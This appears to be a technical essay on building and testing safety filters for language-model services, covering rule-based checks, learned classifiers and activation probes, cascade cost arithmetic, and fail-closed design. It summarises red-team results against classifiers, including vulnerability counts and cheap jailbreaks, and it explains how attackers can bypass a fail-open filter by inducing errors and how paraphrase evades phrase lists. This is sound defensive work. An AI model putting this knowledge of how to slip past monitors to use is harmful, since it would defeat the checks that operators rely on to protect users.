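    return ALLOW
```

The decision function is pure, which means its result depends only on its arguments and it changes nothing outside itself. Other code calls the detector, looks up the policy and writes any logs before or after the function runs.

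Since the wrapper only needs something with a `score` function, a test can hand it a stub, a stand-in that returns whatever the test needs. Here are some of the cases, all with a threshold of 0.5:

| Stub result | Policy on a violation | Policy on an error | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.12 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Score 0.50 | Block | Block | Block |
| Score 0.90 | Log only | Block | Allow and log |
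| Timeout | Block | Fail closed | Block |
| Timeout | Block | Fail open | Allow |
| Exception | Block | Degraded service | Use the backup detector |
| "Not a number" as the score | Block | Fail closed | Block |

The second row catches the mistake of writing `>` instead of `>=`. The last row guards against a more obscure mistake involving NaN ("not a number"), the special value programming languages use for failed calculations. Comparing NaN with the threshold always gives false. Without the range check in the wrapper, the filter would therefore let the message through if a detector returned NaN, even though the operator had chosen to fail closed.

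There are few enough combinations to test them all. Suppose the stub has six behaviours: it can return a score below, at or above the threshold, time out, raise an exception or return something unreadable. With three possible actions on a violation and three on an error, that makes $6 \times 3 \times 3 = 54$ cases, which a computer can run in well under a second. None requires waiting for a real timeout or breaking a server.

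This separation is older than language models. Baracaldo describes the usual arrangement in access control, where an enforcement point intercepts the request, a decision point evaluates it, and policies are stored separately so that administrators can change them without touching the application. She recommends the same design for AI applications.

Testing with stubs cannot establish whether the real detector's scores are accurate. *VeriGuard* (2025) has a similar limit. It generates policy functions and verifies them before use, but in its experiments a language model fills in the functions' arguments while the agent runs. The verification therefore covers what a function does with its arguments, but the model can still supply incorrect ones.

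### Test suites for content

Anyone can work out the correct verdict on a card number, but for hate speech people first have to agree on what the correct verdicts are. A functional test suite collects cases with agreed verdicts and tests each kind of content separately. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) credits an earlier method, CheckList, with showing that overall accuracy can hide important failures in language software.

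Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to hate-speech detectors in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate and wrote 29 tests. Eighteen cover kinds of hateful content, such as direct threats, and eleven cover harmless content that resembles it, such as a sentence that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Five annotators labelled every case. The team then removed ambiguous cases, along with any others built from the same templates, which left 3,728.

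The separate tests exposed opposite faults in two commercial products. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, recognised every direct threat but correctly passed only 15.6% of the sentences that quoted hate to denounce it. SiftNinja passed 79.8% of those sentences but recognised only 4.5% of the direct threats. An operator who saw a single accuracy figure for each product would not know which fault to expect.

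*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 22 tests per language and 13,579 validated cases in all. The detectors are now large language models, but before fine-tuning they still do worst on statements that quote or refer to hate in order to denounce it.

Producing such suites takes a lot of human work. Ng and colleagues also had a language model write 19,802 further cases, but when native speakers checked a sample, only 72% met all the quality criteria. Automated scoring can be even less reliable. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) turned developers' published safety claims into tests and altered the prompts to look for failures. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to comply with a request it had previously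 refused, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. A filter is easier to score than a chat model because it returns one of a few fixed values, but people still have to check that each altered prompt has the correct label.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that developers can unit-test both rule-based filters and classifiers with the same prompts, and warns that a fixed suite becomes outdated as models and their use change. The results are especially easy to interpret for a deterministic detector, because if a test passed yesterday and fails today, someone has changed the code, the configuration or the test.

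### What rules miss

Functional suites also show why rules alone are not enough. A rule that blocks an insult also blocks a sentence that quotes the insult to condemn it, and an exception for quotation marks would let real insults through. Rules also miss paraphrases. Saboo and Dong's gateway checks for a list of suspicious phrases but misses their own example of a malicious request, because its wording differs slightly from every phrase on the list. Learned detectors generally handle rewording better, though they also make mistakes.

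Context is even harder for rules to handle. Díaz and colleagues, who favour combining rules with learned defences, give the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. The user may have asked for an emailed summary, or an attacker may be stealing the document, but a simple rule about reading and sending treats both cases the same way.

Rules also need upkeep. In *Persona Guardrail*, which describes Uber's production system, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) object that deterministic rules are hard to scale across different kinds of agents. *NOMOS* (2026) argues that hand-written checks on tool calls have the same problem, because they move the bottleneck from the model to the engineer who has to write and maintain them. A company with twenty applications, ten tools in each and three rules per tool would have to maintain 600 rules.

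Defenders of deterministic detectors can accept most of this and still argue for using them widely. Baracaldo sorts policies by how precisely someone can define them. Code can enforce a precise policy, such as a list of forbidden words, but a vague one, such as "prevent hateful speech", needs a learned detector. It is a mistake to use a model to enforce a policy that code could enforce exactly. Her own example of a precise policy, removing social security numbers and names, is only half convincing, because social security numbers have a fixed format but pattern matching can't determine whether "Rose" is a customer's name or a flower.

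For the pharmacy, the suitable rules might look like this:

| Subject | A rule that code can enforce exactly | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Reject messages over 20,000 characters | Whether a short message is harmful |
| Format | Accept a refund request only if it contains an order number, an amount and nothing else | Whether the customer deserves the refund |
| Secrets | Redact valid card numbers and anything with the prefix of the shop's own keys | Passwords, which have no fixed form |
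| Permitted tools | Let the assistant cancel only the orders of the customer who is logged in | Whether the customer meant to cancel |

Existing systems already enforce rules of this kind. *guardscope* (2026) lists Presidio, a component that finds and redacts sensitive data in what agents send to tools. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes a system that requires a model's output to match a fixed format before any other system acts on it, and allows the model to use only tools on a list. The paper reports no unsafe responses in 500 adversarial trials, but the system also includes a learned classifier, so the result cannot be attributed to the rules alone.

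The objection about paraphrase is much weaker when a rule checks the action instead of the conversation. A customer can word a refund request in endless ways, but the refund tool receives a number. In Saboo and Dong's example, the malicious request gets past the phrase list, but the crude rule on amounts would still stop the $10,000 refund. Díaz and colleagues suggest blocking purchases above $500 and asking the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. Tests at $99.99, $100, $500 and $500.01 would check both limits, and to write them the developer would have to decide whether "between" includes $100 and $500.

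Checking actions can also help when a decision depends on context. The pharmacy's cancellation rule remains deterministic as long as the application passes it the customer's identity and the order's owner. No database records what the customer meant, so a rule can at most require her to confirm the cancellation.

Language models can reduce the work of maintaining rules without making the filter less predictable. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses one model to translate prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a formal policy language, with a critic to find faults in the drafts. A deterministic engine then enforces the finished rules. This is a sensible use of a model because engineers can read and test the rules before they affect any customer. But a formal check can only show that a rule has certain properties, and the policy document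 may have been ambiguous, so someone who knows the shop's business still has to write the test cases and decide the right answers.

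## The case for learned detectors

Rules in code work poorly when harm depends on meaning and context. Supporters of learned detectors would instead train a model on examples of harmful and harmless content to tell the two apart.

Chen tested detectors on questions about legal compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign website breaks a particular article of the criminal law. These questions can contain the same alarming words as a message that incites the crime, even though the user only wants to know the law. On 238 harmless questions of this kind, a classifier based on word frequencies wrongly flagged 14 (5.9%). A language model with 322 million parameters, which Chen had trained on similar questions, wrongly flagged one.

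Before that training, however, the same language model flagged 85 of the 238, six times as many as the word-frequency classifier. The training also lowered its accuracy on a broader set of 2,100 safety questions from 60.3% to 56.8%, and accuracy recovered only when Chen mixed general examples back in. A language model is therefore not automatically a good detector. The best evidence for learned detectors comes from systems that developers have fitted to one policy and run on real traffic. Anthropic and Uber have each described such a system in detail.

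### Judging the prompt and the response together

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are based on a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not do. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, the company's model Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class of chemical weapons and their ingredients. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial conversations, then trains the classifiers on those conversations. People still have to write the rules, but they don't have to foresee every wording.

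The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased compute use by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this system in several steps in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the prompt that produced it. When the pharmacy's assistant answers "Yes, you can take both together", for example, the advice is good for some pairs of medicines and dangerous for others. A detector that reads only the response cannot tell which pair the customer asked about.

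The exchange classifier first scores the prompt. As the model writes, it then scores each new batch of tokens together with everything before it, storing its earlier calculations to avoid repeating them. Anthropic did not need to train a new classifier for this, because its existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, mainly because a larger model now processed the responses.

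To compare the two systems, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one.

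The rate of vulnerabilities per query fell by about half, but two vulnerabilities are very few to base a comparison on. If the systems were equally robust and the queries independent, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The argument about context is more convincing than these counts.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on every exchange is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a cheap detector checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a costlier one. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

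$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

Anthropic's first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of exchanges. With the cost of the second stage set to 1, this gives

$$C = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43.$$

The cascade thus costs 43% as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for $0.333/0.433$, or 77%, of that cost, so a cheaper first stage is the obvious way to save more. At these prices, the cascade would stop saving money if the first stage escalated two thirds of the traffic.

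The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, a larger reduction than this calculation can explain. A newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient pipeline reduce compute by a factor of three even without the cascade.

A cascade also changes both kinds of wrong verdict. It blocks a legitimate exchange only if both stages flag it, but it misses a harmful one if either stage lets it through. Let $f_1$ be the share of legitimate exchanges that the first stage escalates and $m_1$ the share of harmful ones that it dismisses. Let $f_2$ and $m_2$ be the second stage's error rates on what it receives. Then

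$$\text{false-block rate} = f_1 f_2, \qquad \text{miss rate} = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2.$$

With made-up but plausible rates of $f_1 = 10\%$, $f_2 = 0.5\%$, $m_1 = 1\%$ and $m_2 = 5\%$, the cascade wrongly blocks 0.05% of legitimate exchanges and misses just under 6% of harmful ones. If the first stage blocked exchanges on its own, it would wrongly block 10% of legitimate ones.

This is why Anthropic could make the first stage so sensitive. A false alarm there uses a little computing time, and the user never notices it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to passing a case up to a manager. However, the second stage receives only what the first stage flags, so the cascade misses everything the first stage misses.

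Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. No method from the paid programme extracted detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme found methods that did, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### Reading the model's activations

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing because the served model has already done most of the work. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

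$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b.$$

Here $a_t$ stands for the activations of all layers at token $t$, and the probe learns $w$ and $b$ in training. A positive score means harm is more likely than not. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, this kind of probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

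A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so Anthropic trains the probe on an average over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

If one token scores 8 and its fifteen neighbours score −2, the average is $(8 - 30)/16$, or about −1.4, and the detector doesn't trigger. If every token in a harmful passage scores 3, the average is 3. In live use, the service replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, so it needs to store only one number, which it updates with each token.

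The training data posed another problem because each label applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations may open with the same innocent chemistry question, and only one may later turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that harmless opening a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each token's contribution to training in proportion to $\exp(\bar{z}_t)$.

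With this weighting, a token with a smoothed score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful conversation, the probe learns mostly from the passages that already score high, and a harmless opening has little effect. In a harmless conversation, a token that wrongly scores high gets a large weight, so training corrects it strongly. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and it did best with both.

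Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges. With only the probe in place, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than with a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and fewer than with a smaller classifier. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so blocking requests on its result alone would hurt students and researchers most.

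Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The two disagreed more about which exchanges were suspicious than two separate classifiers did, which suggests that they miss different attacks. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the test data itself, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier scores the exchange too, and the decision depends on a weighted sum:

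$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In this example, the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the filter blocks any response whose weighted sum is above 0, a threshold chosen only for illustration. If the second-stage classifier's score is −3, the sum is −0.25 and the response goes out. If its score is −1, the sum is 0.65 and the filter blocks the response. The classifier can therefore overrule the probe, but only if its score is negative enough.

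Google has arrived at a similar design for a different kind of misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging over the whole prompt is part of the problem. If 50 harmful tokens score 6 and the other 9,950 score −1, the average is about −0.97, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful passage. One of their improved probes scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which here would be 6.

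The cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Flash handled 8% of the prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt still did better than Flash. Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini.

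### A month of traffic and 1,736 hours of attacks

Anthropic ran its final system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording verdicts without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so about 50 of every 100,000 exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

Because the probe is almost free, the cost of this system is close to $0.055\,c_2$. That is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's $0.43\,c_2$, and the measured costs agree:

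| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate prompt and response classifiers) | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing cost of serving Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. A developer that runs its own model can no longer easily reject learned detectors as too expensive.

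In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for their own version of the first-generation classifiers to 0.05% for the final system. Anthropic describes the improvement as an 87% drop, but that figure starts from 0.38%, which comes from the 2025 paper on the first classifiers. The final system also refuses more than either of the two systems before it.

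The paper's 0.05% is the share of all queries that were flagged, whether or not the flag was right, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Real requests for help with such weapons are presumably rare, so the false-block rate is probably close to 0.05% and can hardly be much higher. The miss rate on real traffic is unknown, because measuring it would require people to check the exchanges that the system let through.

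Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. At the last generation's rate, they would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts. If the two systems were equally robust, a result this good would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

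The rounds of testing also differed. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave the red-teamers sample questions with marking schemes. The table is therefore good evidence that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute the filter needs without noticeably weakening it, but only suggestive evidence that the filter became stronger.

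Adaptive attackers still get past learned filters. The latest independent assessment, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports reliable jailbreaks for under $300 against the combined safeguards of two leading models, but none against two others.

Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, although they published the paper at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference. It covers only one group of topics that ordinary conversations seldom touch, so the low refusal rate may not carry over to subjects where harmless questions are common, as the trouble with Fable 5's biology classifier later in 2026 showed. The researchers warn that bugs in the surrounding software can defeat even a perfect classifier, but they do not report what the service does when a classifier times out or crashes.

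### Keeping an agent to its job

Uber's Persona Guardrail addresses a different problem, which is whether a request falls within an agent's job. A ride-booking assistant should not give medical advice, even if the advice is sound. Pal and colleagues describe each agent's job in a plain-language allowlist of acceptable kinds of requests and responses. A language model writes the first draft from the agent's code and product documents. Developers can add a blocklist of things to refuse.

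A second language model then acts as the detector. It takes the lists and the customer's message as input and outputs a single token, allow or block. If the message passes, the agent handles it, and the detector checks the agent's response before the customer receives it.

Uber compared four ways of building the detector:

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Accuracy | Performance across different agents | Operational complexity |
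|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | Finds the stored examples closest to the message | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Learns from labelled examples for each agent | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Hybrid | Uses similarity search for clear cases and a language model for the rest | High | High | High |
| Language model with written lists | Reads the lists with every message | High | High | Low |

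Pal and colleagues publish these ratings only in words, so readers cannot tell how far apart the designs are. The practical argument for the last design is that when an agent gains a new ability, its developers edit a sentence in the allowlist, whereas they would have to retrain a fine-tuned classifier or add new examples for similarity search. The same model can also serve every agent, which answers much of the complaint about maintaining hundreds of coded rules.

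Uber wanted a verdict in under 100 ms, which ruled out models available only on other companies' servers. The smallest model it tried, Qwen2.5-3B, was fast enough but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. This model approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests, with a median time of 95 ms.

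A slower candidate, Qwen3-VL-30B, let through 7% of a set of generic attacks, while the chosen model let through 15%. Uber accepted about twice as many missed attacks to save 55 ms and block slightly fewer legitimate requests.

To measure the value of the lists, Pal and colleagues built a benchmark around four imaginary agents, for office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. The main comparison used 2,000 messages, of which 996 deserved blocking because they were either attacks or outside the agent's job. The same model judged all of them each time, with different instructions:

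| What the model was given | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-block rate | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| Allowlist after one revision | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

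The revised allowlist cut the miss rate from 25.0% to 4.7% without blocking more legitimate messages. The blocklist alone caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of out-of-scope requests, because it could not cover everything outside an agent's job. The pharmacy's blocklist would have the same gap, since nobody writing it would think to forbid questions about train timetables. This result is not evidence against blocklists in code, however, because the same language model applied the blocklist here.

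Whether a blocklist is worth adding to an allowlist depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Pal and colleagues conclude that it adds nothing useful, but on the benchmark it prevented 27 of the 47 remaining misses while causing 46 more false blocks. A bank might accept that trade if the misses were attempts to move money. For ordinary customer service, Uber's preference for the allowlist alone is probably right. Nearly half the benchmark deserved blocking but very little live traffic does, so the additional false blocks would greatly outnumber the misses prevented.

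The benchmark also makes the task easier than it is in practice. Its labels follow the same allowlists that the model reads, so it measures how well the model applies a list, not whether the list is correct. Revising an allowlist after studying its errors could also have inflated the score, but Pal and colleagues checked for this with held-out messages. Accuracy on those messages rose from 91.9% to 96.1% after one revision and to 96.7% after a second.

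Some messages have no obvious correct verdict, such as one in which a customer asks where her order is and also requests a birthday poem for her daughter. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a legitimate request with something out of scope or malicious. If the operator considers such messages acceptable, the false-block rate rises from 3.6% to 17.1%. A more helpful service would answer the question about the order and decline the rest, but the detector can only allow or block the whole message.

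The filter's speed held up fairly well under load. These are the times for one call on a single accelerator chip:

| Load | Median | 90% of calls finish within | 99% of calls finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 requests per second | 19 ms | 57 ms | 77 ms |
| 50 requests per second | 25 ms | 61 ms | 104 ms |

Uber's detector is faster than guard models that write out their verdicts because it produces only one token and about 93% of its input is fixed instructions, which lets the server reuse earlier calculations. Uber also rejects inputs over 4,096 tokens before they reach the model. Its reported times exclude network delays, and each exchange needs two calls.

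The slowest calls matter for the choice between failing open and failing closed. At 50 requests per second, a strict 100 ms limit would turn at least one call in a hundred into a detector error. Pal and colleagues explain that the remaining servers keep working when one fails, but they do not say whether a message passes or stops when no verdict arrives.

They report a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production across various agents, but they give no sample sizes. Like Anthropic's paper, theirs is a developer's account of its own product. The guardrail also judges one message at a time and does not inspect the agent's tool calls. An assistant could therefore cancel the wrong customer's order and then send an acceptable confirmation, so the coded rule that checks who owns the order would still be necessary.

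## The case for failing closed

When a detector returns no verdict on a message, supporters of failing closed would block it, and their reasons are older than language models.

### The argument

A detector error is no evidence that a message is safe. In the earlier example, where 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, the filter allows 98,911 requests, of which 10, or about 0.01%, are harmful. If the detector crashes for reasons unrelated to content, the unchecked requests are harmful at the original rate of 0.1%. Treating an error as an "allow" verdict therefore underestimates the risk about tenfold.

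This alone does not justify blocking every unjudged request, because 999 of every 1,000 are legitimate. Blocking them all is better only if letting one harmful request through is more than 999 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one. That may be true of requests for help with a chemical weapon, but probably not of most harmful messages to a pharmacy.

The balance changes if users can cause errors. By Bayes' rule,

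$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{harmful})\,P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{error})}.$$

Suppose errors affect 0.1% of legitimate requests, but people sending harmful requests have learned to cause an error half the time. The same traffic then produces about 100 errors on legitimate requests and 50 on harmful ones. A third of the requests the filter fails to judge are harmful, so blocking them all is better if letting a harmful request through is more than twice as bad as blocking a legitimate one.

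These numbers are invented, but the weakness occurs in real software. GitHub's security advisory *External authentication can be bypassed by downstream connections that use PROXY protocol* describes a flaw in Envoy, a widely used network proxy. Clients could bypass Envoy's authorization check by making it fail, but only where the operator had chosen to fail open. Users who can make a safety filter fail can bypass it in the same way if it fails open.

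Operators also notice a failure sooner when the filter fails closed. The pharmacy's customers complain if its filter fails closed, but if it fails open, the chat works as usual and nobody has a reason to look for a fault. Portal's *Fail-closed semantics*, the documentation of a small tool that enforces policies on server clusters, describes a check that fails open as "silently absent". Portal's developers expect operators to discover a fault within minutes instead of months if the check fails closed, though they offer no measurements. An alarm that counts unchecked messages would help operators notice sooner when a filter fails open, but somebody has to build the alarm and respond to it.

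Some harms are also permanent. A customer can resend a blocked message five minutes later, but the pharmacy cannot take back a card number that it has sent to another company's model. Failing open is easier to defend for Gatekeeper, a tool that checks changes to server clusters. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed*, written for Gatekeeper 3.17, explains that the tool fails open by default and relies on a later audit to find any forbidden configurations that got in. These stay in the cluster until someone removes them, so finding them late still helps. An audit of chat logs can find a dangerous answer only after the user has read it.

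### Where the principle comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" next to complete mediation among their principles, and credited E. Glaser with suggesting the idea in 1965. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Designers of a large system will overlook some cases, so "a default of lack of permission is safer" (quoted on Shostack + Friends Blog). A mistake in such a system tends to keep out someone who should have access, and that person soon reports the problem.

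Content filters mostly allow anything in which they find no fault, rather than blocking everything that isn't explicitly permitted. Failing closed applies the principle of blocking by default to one part of the filter, by letting nothing pass until the detector has finished and returned a verdict. It does not stop harmful content that the detector examines and wrongly approves.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a control for failures in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, which is at Revision 5.2.0 according to FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*. The control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(18) Fail Secure*, begins: "Prevent systems from entering unsecure states in the event of an operational failure". It covers boundary devices such as firewalls and application gateways. A failure must not let outside information in or allow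 an unauthorised release. These two requirements correspond roughly to a filter's checks on prompts and responses.

People who cite NIST's control in support of failing closed may overlook that it forbids only unsecure states, so a service that switched to an adequate backup detector could arguably comply without shutting off traffic. Under an older, stricter requirement on STIG Viewer (2015), a site that republishes US military security rules, "all traffic will be subsequently denied" after a failure. NIST also wrote its control with network devices in mind, so it is at most a good analogy for a shop's chat filter.

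The software weakness catalogue maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit, is stricter. *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, entry CWE-636, covers any product designed to respond to an error by entering a less secure state when a safer one is available. Blocking is nearly always available, so on a literal reading even a slightly weaker backup detector would count as a weakness. In one of MITRE's examples, a network switch broadcasts traffic to everyone once its address table overflows, which an attacker can cause. MITRE attributes the weakness mostly to a wish to "fail functional" and save on administration and support. That explanation is a little unfair to an operator who keeps a chat running because patients need answers.

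OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a list of the ten main security risks in web applications, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to the list in 2025. The category covers 24 weaknesses, including failing open, according to shoulder.dev's *Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions (A10:2025)*. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) reports that OWASP advises applications to "fail closed" by rolling back the whole transaction. For an agent, this means undoing completed steps as well as blocking the next one. If the pharmacy's assistant has cancelled an order and the check on the refund then fails, the pharmacy should restore the order, because otherwise the customer has neither the medicine nor the money.

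### A default of "block" in code

A filter that fails closed should start from a blocking outcome and change it only when the detector explicitly approves the message:

```
function check(text):
    outcome = UNAVAILABLE        # blocks; set before anything can fail
    try, for at most 250 ms:
        policy = load_policy()
        score = detector.score(text)
        if 0 <= score < policy.threshold:
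            outcome = ALLOW
        else if policy.threshold <= score <= 1:
            outcome = REFUSED
    on timeout or any exception:
        leave outcome as it is
    return outcome

outcome = check(message)
if outcome is ALLOW: send message to the model
else:                return the error code for outcome
```

Only one line can produce ALLOW, so a reviewer can quickly check what must happen before the code reaches it. A crash, a timeout or an unreadable score leaves the outcome at its default, UNAVAILABLE. The calling code must also test for ALLOW. If it tested for REFUSED and sent everything else to the model, requests marked UNAVAILABLE would get through.

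When an error occurred, the earlier decision function looked up the action to take in the operator's policy. That works for most errors, but if the policy file is corrupt, there is no setting to read. This version sets the default in the code and loads the policy inside the protected block, so a corrupt file triggers the default. It does not catch mistakes in a policy that loads properly. If someone types a threshold of 5 instead of 0.5, every valid score is below it and every message passes, so the code should also reject thresholds outside the range 0 to 1.

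The deadline matters because a detector that hangs raises no exception, so without one the customer's message would wait indefinitely. The gateway should enforce the deadline, since a detector that has stopped responding can't be relied on to enforce its own time limit.

Compare this shorter version, which a developer might write to keep a faulty detector from crashing the chat:

```
function is_safe(text):
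    try:
        return detector.score(text) < 0.5
    on any exception:
        return true
```

If the pharmacy's key for the detector service expires overnight, every call raises an exception and every message counts as safe. The function can return only true or false, so the rest of the service cannot distinguish an approved message from an unchecked one, and the logs will show no violations. Replacing `true` with `false` in the last line would stop the unchecked messages, but the logs would then record every one of them as a violation.

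timetobuildbob, in *Fail-Closed*, describes a similar mistake in gptme, an AI agent with a permission check for its tools. If the check raised an exception, the agent went ahead. The developers changed this to a refusal and renamed the accompanying test, whose name had ended in "exception_auto_allows", so that it now ends in "exception_denies". The old test had passed precisely because the agent behaved unsafely. A test with a stub is useful only if somebody has first decided correctly what should happen on an error. Even after the change, gptme fails closed only where someone has configured a permission system.

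### Telling an outage from a refusal

The pharmacy's code has separate outcomes for a refusal and an error because clients should respond to them differently. In HTTP, status codes from 400 to 499 mean that something is wrong with the request, and codes from 500 to 599 mean that something is wrong with the server. A sensible scheme for the pharmacy would be:

| What happened | Status | What the client should do |
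|---|---|---|
| The detector found a violation | 403, with the code `policy_refusal` | Tell the customer, and do not resend the message |
| The detector timed out or crashed | 503, with the code `filter_unavailable` and a Retry-After header | Wait the stated number of seconds, then try again |
| The message was too long to check | 413, with the code `too_long_to_check` | Ask the customer to shorten the message |

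Both of the last two rows are detector errors, but trying again helps only with the first of them.

By default, Envoy sends 403 for both refusals and errors. luvk1412 (2025), in *Support for custom error code when extAuth fails*, complains that this misleads clients, because they seem to lack permission when the authorization server is actually down. Using the same code also breaks monitoring that counts 5xx responses as downtime and 4xx responses as normal service. The operator's dashboard could show full availability while the filter rejected every request. Unless the operator gives errors a separate code, an outage is therefore much easier to overlook than the case for failing closed assumes.

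The stated purpose of another request to Envoy's developers, *Support for sending response body, headers, and status code to client*, is to send a Retry-After header with a 503. Envoy now lets an authorization service that has an internal error set its own status and headers. An unreachable service can't do this, so the operator still has to change the default status.

Streaming complicates this because the gateway cannot change the status to 503 once it has begun sending an answer with status 200, so it has to report a later detector error inside the stream. Distinct codes also reveal to an attacker that a message caused an error. This is a minor drawback when the filter fails closed, because the error does not get the message through, but the information would be valuable to an attacker if the filter failed open.

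### The defaults in Kubernetes and Envoy

Engineers faced the same choice in general infrastructure before AI filters existed. Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, can send each proposed change to an external checking service, an "admission webhook", before accepting it. Envoy can consult an external service before passing on a request. Both fail closed unless the operator decides otherwise:

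| | Kubernetes admission webhooks | Envoy external authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Default on an error | Reject (`failurePolicy: Fail`) | Deny (`failure_mode_allow: false`) |
| Setting that fails open | `failurePolicy: Ignore` | `failure_mode_allow: true` |
| Default time limit | 10 seconds | 200 milliseconds for gRPC calls |
| How operators can spot errors | A label on each counted rejection | Separate counters for denials, errors and errors let through |

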